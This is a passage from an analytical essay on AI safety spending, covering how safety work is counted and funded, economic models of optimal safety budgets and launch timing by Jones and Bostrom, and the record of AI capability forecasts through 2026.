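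Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, deal with relabelling by deliberately defining capability work broadly, because they would rather count harmless work than miss capability work. They say the simplest rule to enforce would be to count everything a company does as capability work, but they depart from it partly so that companies can still use compute to improve safety. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible.

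These choices make sense for a speed limit but work poorly for judging neglect. A strict rule counts mixed safety work as capability work, and ignoring work that uses few resources leaves out much of what safety researchers do. The resulting figure would therefore understate a company's safety effort. A more generous rule would be easier to abuse. It would help if companies reported mixed work separately, so that readers could calculate the figure with mixed work counted either way.

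The measurements would also be only modestly precise. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to detect a fall in capability research from 64% of compute to 30%. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the whole safety share in their example. They also say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

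### Grants, government budgets and people

Money for safety work outside the companies comes mostly from a few philanthropic funders, and it is growing fast. The main funders gave about $550 million in 2025 and may give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough and include some money twice, because funders give to each other.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates philanthropic funding for AI safety. It lists about $400 million of 2025 grants in its funds for AI and for global catastrophic risks in general, and it also makes unlisted grants. A plausible guess for its 2026 total is $1 billion. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025. The running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, and doubling that increase gives about $350 million for the year. The OpenAI Foundation,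 a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants by mid-2026, and its AI grants might reach $250 million. Its programme includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, so a narrow definition of safety would exclude part of it.

Government spending is smaller and harder to add up, because nobody seems to publish an international total. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, said in 2025 that its budget was £66 million a year. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for a similar institute in its 2024 budget, and Congress allowed the US institute up to $10 million for 2024. These figures leave out research councils' grants to universities and are already old.

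Counts of people are even older. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese went through safety organisations one by one and estimated about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others, such as policy researchers, up from about 400 in total in 2022. He had to estimate the size of many teams, including those inside companies, which don't regularly publish their safety headcount. The total must also miss most of the academics who work on safety part of the time. This matters because most recent conference papers on safety come from outside the dedicated groups. The 1,100 is best read as the size of the dedicated field in 2025 and a minimum for the number of people doing any safety research.

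### Ratios that mislead

These sums are small compared with what the companies spend. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. The whole industry's investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. The $1.8 billion of grants is 0.18% of $1 trillion, so the industry spends more than $500 on building AI for every dollar of grants for making it safe.

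That ratio is close to meaningless. The numerator leaves out what the companies themselves spend on safety. The denominator is mostly spending on things other than research, such as buildings, power equipment and chips that will run for years, many of them to serve customers. Much of it has little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and much of the rest recommends videos, selects advertisements or runs smaller models. Adding the developers' own spending to the trillion would count many of the same chips twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from the companies that bought them.

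A fairer comparison counts only research on both sides. If Anthropic's research took between half and three quarters of its $10 billion in the third quarter, and the 6% from that week in July held all quarter, its safety research used $300 million to $450 million worth of compute in three months. Two such quarters would exceed everything the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025. The estimate is crude and leaves out salaries, which may well cost more than compute in safety work. But it shows that the companies have probably become the largest funders of AI safety research, and that counting only grants misses most of the money.

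A safety team's share of spending also depends on how fast the company grows. Anthropic's compute spending rises about fourfold a year. If a safety team's budget doubled every year, its share would halve, from 6% to 3% to 1.5%, even as the team did more work. Whether that counts as neglect depends on whether the hazard grows with the models or with the number of unsolved problems, and spending records are not enough to determine which. Even 6% is far below the third of research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024.

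## Deciding how much safety work would be enough

A company that devotes 6% of its research compute to safety should devote more if the next dollar would do more good there than where it goes now. Returns normally shrink as spending grows, so at some point the next dollar would do equal good in either place, and moving more money to safety would be a mistake. That point could be at 6% or at 60%, and the current split is not evidence of where it is.

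Comparing the two sides requires a dollar value for each. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. There are some 340 million Americans, so removing a one-in-a-million chance that they all die is worth about $3.4 billion. A billion dollars of safety work therefore covers its cost if it cuts the risk of extinction by about three in ten million. But if spending the same billion on capability work would bring forward medicines and other benefits worth $5 billion, safety work would have to cut the risk by about 1.5 in a million to match it.

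### Jones's formula

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turned this kind of comparison into a formula. He imagines a typical person with income y, who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

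u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the life still to come, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

The left side is the satisfaction that one more dollar of consumption would have given. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, times what survival is worth. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives Jones's result:

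x / c = η × δ × v

The left side is now the ratio of spending on risk reduction to consumption. On the right, δ is the risk, η is the responsiveness of risk to spending (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%), and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of present consumption.

For a cautious estimate, Jones takes a responsiveness of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would turn a risk of 1% into one of 0.9999%. He sets the risk at 1% over two decades, although the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The formula then gives

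0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

With a responsiveness ten times lower, it gives

0.001 × 1% × 180 = 0.18%

Jones reads the first result as a case for spending at least 1.8% of GDP. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), so even 0.18% would be about $56 billion. Neither figure includes any value for future generations.

Responsiveness changes as spending grows, so Jones also built a fuller model. In its baseline, the 1% risk arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Halving the risk lowers this to 8.3%, and counting one future generation raises it to 29.5%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about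 two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. If spending is five times less effective than in the baseline, the best amount is also zero.

### A correction to the figures

These percentages appear to be much too high by Jones's own numbers. He values removing the whole 1% risk at about 1.2 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP. In his model, that lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP, so the programme would cost about four times what it gains. The cause seems to be mismatched units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of life in years of income but treats income as arriving in ten-year blocks.

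When both are measured in years, the best amount to spend is zero in the baseline case and in most of the simulated ones. But the result depends heavily on the risk. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and at 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

The short formula needs the same correction. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP spread over the whole period, so over ten years it comes to 0.18% a year. The table shows what the formula implies for the United States.

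| Risk of extinction | Responsiveness 0.01 | Responsiveness 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18% of GDP a year ($56 billion) | 0.018% ($5.6 billion) |
| 5% | 0.9% ($280 billion) | 0.09% ($28 billion) |

Outsiders can estimate about $3 billion to $4 billion a year of safety spending, which consists of philanthropic grants and the compute for Anthropic's safety research. Other companies' spending, and salaries, would add an unknown amount. Present spending therefore falls far short in three of the four cells, but it may already be about right in the $5.6 billion cell. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and that money does little to reduce it can reasonably deny that there is a shortfall, at least for preventing extinction.

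The short formula always recommends some spending, while the fuller model can recommend none, because the two assume different returns on the first dollars spent. The short formula uses a fixed responsiveness, so every doubling of the budget cuts risk by the same proportion, and doubling a small budget is cheap. In the fuller model's baseline, the first billion dollars removes only about one part in 45,000 of the removable risk, hardly more than the thousandth billion does. The fixed responsiveness seems closer to the truth for a young field with many inexpensive ideas still untried, so the corrected baseline is a poor reason to stop all safety work.

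### How much does the money buy?

Every figure in the table depends on a responsiveness that nobody has measured. Jones offers 0.01 as plausible but cites no evidence for it. Tests can show that a technique makes a model deceive its users less often, but nobody knows how to convert that reduction into a change in the probability of extinction.

Another economist's model shows how widely reasonable guesses can differ. Gan considers a company that starts with 5% of its compute on safety and 45% on serving customers, then goes through 18 months of very fast progress. During that time, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received, and the company uses the freed compute for safety research, most of it early. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. With Jones's responsiveness of 0.01, even moving all the customers'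 compute to safety, a tenfold increase in safety compute, would cut a 75% risk only to about 73%. Gan's numbers also depend on judgements about risk, so they don't refute Jones's guess, but they show that 0.01 could be far too low as well as too high.

There may also be too few able researchers to hire. About 1,100 people worked in the dedicated AI safety field in 2025, and most senior machine-learning researchers at the leading companies earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year. At $1 million each, $5.6 billion would pay 5,600 of them for a year, five times as many people as the field had. There are also few people to choose which projects to fund. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away $140 million in 2025 with three investigators. Some campaigners conclude that safety research can't absorb billions, and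 would spend the money on films, advertising and lobbying, which can. That might lead to laws that force companies to do more safety work.

There are fairly good replies to this. Coefficient Giving's team roughly tripled both its staff and its grants within a year, and one of its members judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. The funder was assessing its own work, but if good projects had run out, one would expect that figure to have fallen. Far more money can be spent on compute than on salaries, and AI agents now do a growing share of research, although people still have to check what they produce. Higher pay could also draw researchers out of capability work. The shortage of people therefore limits how fast spending can usefully grow, but has much less bearing on the level it should reach in ten years. Meanwhile, the most useful spending may be on training researchers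 and grantmakers.

Some safety spending may add to the risk. Suppose a project removes five chances in a million of catastrophe, but its spillover into capability research brings dangerous systems forward and adds three. The net gain is two, and the project would do harm if the spillover added more than five. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing safety's share of compute before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. The obvious remedy is to favour projects with little spillover. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for safety work that advances capability, so grants and public money do most good on safety work that nobody could sell.

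Even a well-informed company acting in its shareholders' interests would spend less on safety than this standard requires, because it would bear only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe. Jones told Gilson that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the danger will remain if it slows down alone. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### The one-third proposal

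Some researchers would rather set a simple minimum. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to what the same bodies spend on capability. The two shares are equal only if capability also gets about a third. If all the remaining money goes to capability, the rule allows two dollars of capability spending for each dollar spent on safety.

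Parity is the only reason they give for choosing a third. At that point they cite *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in which Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) give several reasons to start safety work early. Hendrycks and colleagues report an estimate that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. They give the example of the internet, whose designers did not plan for security and whose users have relied on patches ever since. They also argue that safety methods, like some mathematical proofs, need years of scrutiny before anyone should rely on them. These are good reasons to spend sooner, but they would support spending a fifth or a half just as well as a third.

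The proposal also covers much more work than Anthropic's 6% does. It includes work on bias, reliability, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending society against misuse. Much of this also improves the product, and Anthropic's strict count leaves out work that serves both purposes. A company reporting 6% might therefore be closer to a third than that figure suggests, though probably still well short of it. A third of Anthropic's research compute would have cost roughly $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, perhaps five or six times as much as its strictly defined safety research used.

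A fixed share has advantages as a rule of thumb, since an auditor can check it and it grows with the company's research. But it depends on the size of the budget, which may not match the hazard. If a company found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model, it would have to do less safety work. A company with harmless products would still have to devote the same third to safety, which would give its managers a strong reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

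### What other industries spend

Comparing AI with aviation, medicines or nuclear power, where mistakes kill people and regulators are strict, would be a natural check, but no reliable figure seems to exist for the share of those industries' budgets that goes to safety. As in AI, the same spending often serves both safety and other purposes. Trials in patients are the most expensive part of developing a drug, but they test whether the drug works as well as whether it harms. An aircraft's second engine keeps it in the air when the first fails, and also helps it take off. Any single percentage for these industries therefore probably depends heavily on what was counted as safety.

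Knowing the share of spending that goes to safety would help little, even if accountants could agree on it. Boeing had long experience of safety engineering when it designed the 737 MAX, but Hendrycks and colleagues recount that it took shortcuts to keep pace with competitors, and 346 people died in two crashes within five months. The important decisions concerned particular design choices and pressure on inspectors.

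AI developers can still adopt the way these industries decide when they have done enough. Companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. Bengio and colleagues want frontier developers to carry the same burden of proof. A company would then spend whatever it needed to make the case, which might be 3% of its budget for a weak model and most of it for a dangerous one. This is a better standard than a fixed share, provided that somebody can write a convincing case. Aircraft engineers can draw on a century of accidents and well-understood physics, but AI developers have neither, and nobody can learn the rate of extinctions by trial and error. For the most capable models, developers might find that no amount of present spending would justify release.

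### The case for accepting more risk

AI may also save lives, which affects how much risk is worth accepting. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer, which economists measure with γ. It depends even more on whether AI also halves the death rate, which in his model would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

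| How fast extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Under the more usual assumptions in the lower two rows, wealth alone justifies little risk. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1%, because a rich person gains little from becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise find very little tolerance for extinction risk in such cases, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Longer life doesn't lose value in this way. A lower chance of dying from cancer and a lower chance of dying from AI are the same kind of good, so people can sensibly trade one for the other.

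These limits apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that safety work may lower the risk and that waiting for it may be best. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. Houlden added the option of a pause in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that some delay was best in certain cases.

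The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability p of killing everyone at once, launching beats never launching when

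(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any p below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait while safety improves. Delay lowers the risk at launch, but people die in the meantime. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1 in 40) and m₁ (1 in 1,400). Whenever the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

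| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety hardly improves, waiting is pointless, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom's more detailed models add a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

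The argument has force, and people who call for long delays rarely estimate how many deaths delay would allow. But it is based only on how long and how well people now alive would live. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics objected that living people also want their children to thrive and humanity to continue, and that a surgeon would ask the patient before operating. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole of ethics, and that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and it matters a great deal because giving humanity's survival any substantial weight lengthens the best delay.

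Other critics pointed out that AI could leave people worse off than if they had died, and that ordinary medical research might lengthen life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that progress against ageing would make longer waits worthwhile. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay lowers the total risk of extinction if AI is a large part of that risk, but raises it if superintelligence would mostly protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases.

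Bostrom argues mainly against waiting, and his argument implies that safety spending is more valuable. If a successful launch would give each person 1,400 years of life, cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. If the starting risk is 20%, a year's delay has to cut it by about two percentage points to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Safety spending doesn't have to meet such a threshold if it leaves the launch date unchanged, but it does if it takes compute from capability research and slows that research down.

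## Forecasting how fast AI capabilities will grow

How much safety work is worth doing this year depends partly on how soon AI will gain particular capabilities. A safeguard that takes three years to build will not be ready for a capability that arrives in two. Some AI forecasts with specific dates are now old enough to check.

### Methods and scoring

The simplest method is to extend a trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR originally estimated that this length doubles every seven months, and that trend can be extended to a future date. More elaborate forecasting models also include chips, investment and the help that AI gives its own developers. Thomas Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has only eight parameters and predicts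 that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

Expert surveys ask many researchers for a date or a probability, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is the time it takes to put machines to work, but different phrasings of the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Prediction markets and models based on compute give dates in the 2030s for similar milestones.

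In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for questions with clear outcomes and deadlines, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. Many tournaments include superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts. Scenario writers instead describe several possible futures in detail, often without probabilities, so that planners can ask what they would need in each.

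The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, which also appeared earlier as a measure of how well AI models judge their own confidence. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecaster who gives 10% to an event that then happens scores

(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The same forecast would have scored 0.01 if the event had not happened, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states f, the score to expect is

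q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when f equals q. A single bad score proves little, since one in ten events with a true chance of 10% will happen. Judging a forecaster takes many questions, preferably unrelated ones.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

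| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these give average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Guessing 50% each time would have scored far better. But four questions are a small sample, and they are closely related, so anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was bound to miss all four.

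The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as they actually did. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's members typically beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula.

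The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their concern about extinction, so their track record gives no good reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists on long-term risk.

### Forecasts made since 2024

People who follow AI closely have made better forecasts over shorter periods. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The group was unusually bullish, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

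| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
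| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exactly right. The group overestimated progress on software repairs and greatly overestimated public concern. It underestimated cybersecurity skills and revenue.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with a weapon. Much of the difference in accuracy between these forecasts and the benchmark forecasts is probably because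 benchmarks have long records to extrapolate from, while data are scarce on AI's effects in the world, which matter more for safety planning.

A larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time of the survey. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

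Less than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) covered in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, came the same month, also with AI.

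A 60% forecast of something that happens scores 0.16, which looks respectable, but the long deadline hides the error in timing. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years means about 6% in the first year:

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

A forecast of 6% for the first year would have scored 0.88. The experts may well have forecast less than 6% for that year, since most of them thought AI would keep improving.

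Other forecasts by the panel also proved too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the harder fourth tier. Willison (2026) noted the model's release on 3 September, more than four years before the forecast's deadline. On a set of hard programming problems, the median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

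In the panel's first answers, the average expert gave a 32% chance that AI would prove at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. In April and May 2026 the organisers repeated an earlier question for the first time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact than they had nine months before. Both groups answered before the mathematical results of the autumn.

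One of the panel's most quoted figures comes from a question about how the panel itself would describe AI progress in 2030. The average expert gave 23% to a "rapid" scenario and 28% to a "slow" one in which AI stays close to its 2025 level. These percentages are predictions of colleagues' opinions rather than direct predictions of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the result after readers objected.

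### Why trends break

Simple trend lines have matched or beaten most people's forecasts, but the lines themselves change. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months instead of seven. If a model can do two-hour tasks now, then in two years models would be able to do tasks of about 22 hours at the old rate and about 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks, at the new one.

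The same data can even support opposite forecasts. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. Such a curve has the form

L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k the growth rate and t₀ the date of fastest growth. Well before t₀ it is almost identical to an exponential, so early data say very little about where the ceiling is. Growth has to stop somewhere, but the slowdown had not appeared by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

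OpenAI provided the most striking example in November 2026, when it published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before further training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Given "I really like", a model assigns some probability to the next word being "chocolate". The loss is the average, over all the words in a test text, of

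−ln(probability given to the correct next word)

A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives 0. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on code it had kept out of their training. Pachocki (2026) published the results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants developers to base shared safety standards on them.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next word rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. At these rates, the loss fell further in nine months than in the previous four years, a drop that the earlier trend would not have predicted.

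The cause is still in dispute, and each explanation implies a different forecast for 2027. AI's growing share of research work might have sped up progress. The commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the delayed research all at once. In that case, the recent pace would be temporary catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays but doubts a third possibility, that the break is partly a flaw in the measurement. OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into pieces.

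Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026) agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not capture this stage.

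Capability indices broke from their trends at other times. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, while the fourth showed no acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in a continuing thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If so, two apparent industry-wide accelerations may be one improvement that reached two companies at different times.

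The loss record broke from its trend in 2026, but two capability indices did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

### Gaps in the data

Better public records would settle some of these disputes. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the available data could not support a forecast. He audited 62 important models using evidence up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR task length, the two figures needed to relate capability to compute. Nineteen of the 27 closed models lacked a compute estimate. The other 35 models, which anyone can download, all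 had compute estimates but no METR task length.

Of the 71 results in the audit that measured performance or real-world effects, 52 came from a single METR programme, so any flaw in its tasks would affect most of this evidence. Costa selected the sample, so the proportions may not hold for AI research generally, but the missing compute figures are still an obstacle.

Changing a test can also change the apparent trend. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Progress that doubled every 7 months on the old test would seem to double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. This difference is too small to explain a drop to 3.5 months, but seven models are too few to measure the effect precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would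 take about 31 models.

### When to start a safeguard

Planners have to act on forecasts like these anyway. Sarma and colleagues advise them to prepare for several plausible futures and to name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider. One trigger they suggest is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research by August 2026. That estimate uses a different definition, but it suggests that this trigger may not be far off.

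A simple rule can tell a planner when a forecast is high enough to act on. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit, and being without it when it is needed would cost 20. Starting now costs 1. Waiting risks a loss of 20, with probability p, where p is the chance of needing the safeguard before it could otherwise be ready. Starting now is better when

20p > 1, or p > 5%

The relevant date is when the safeguard would be ready, which can be long after the decision. If a test for a dangerous capability takes a year to develop, a company that waits a year to start will have it in two years. The 5% then applies to the chance that the capability arrives during the second year, because starting now would not help if it arrived in the first.

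Under this rule, many disagreements about AI don't affect the decision to start. Someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both start. Disagreements still matter when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In 2022, a planner who faced these costs and needed a safeguard ready before AI won olympiad gold would have started if they used the experts' forecast of 8.6%, but waited if they used the superforecasters' 2.3%.

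When forecasters disagree and seem equally credible, the planner should use the average of their estimates, because the median can hide a serious minority view. If five forecasters give probabilities of 1%, 1%, 1%, 15% and 22%, the median is 1% but the average is 8%, which is high enough to start preparing.

The rule assumes that the safeguard prevents the entire loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would double to 10%. The rule also assumes that the planner knows both the cost and the loss, that the cost of 1 includes any benefits lost through delay, and that a loss of 20 is 20 times as bad as a loss of 1. For a catastrophe that nobody could recover from, the loss might have to be set at 20,000, which would lower the threshold to 0.005%, far below any probability that the forecasting record can verify.

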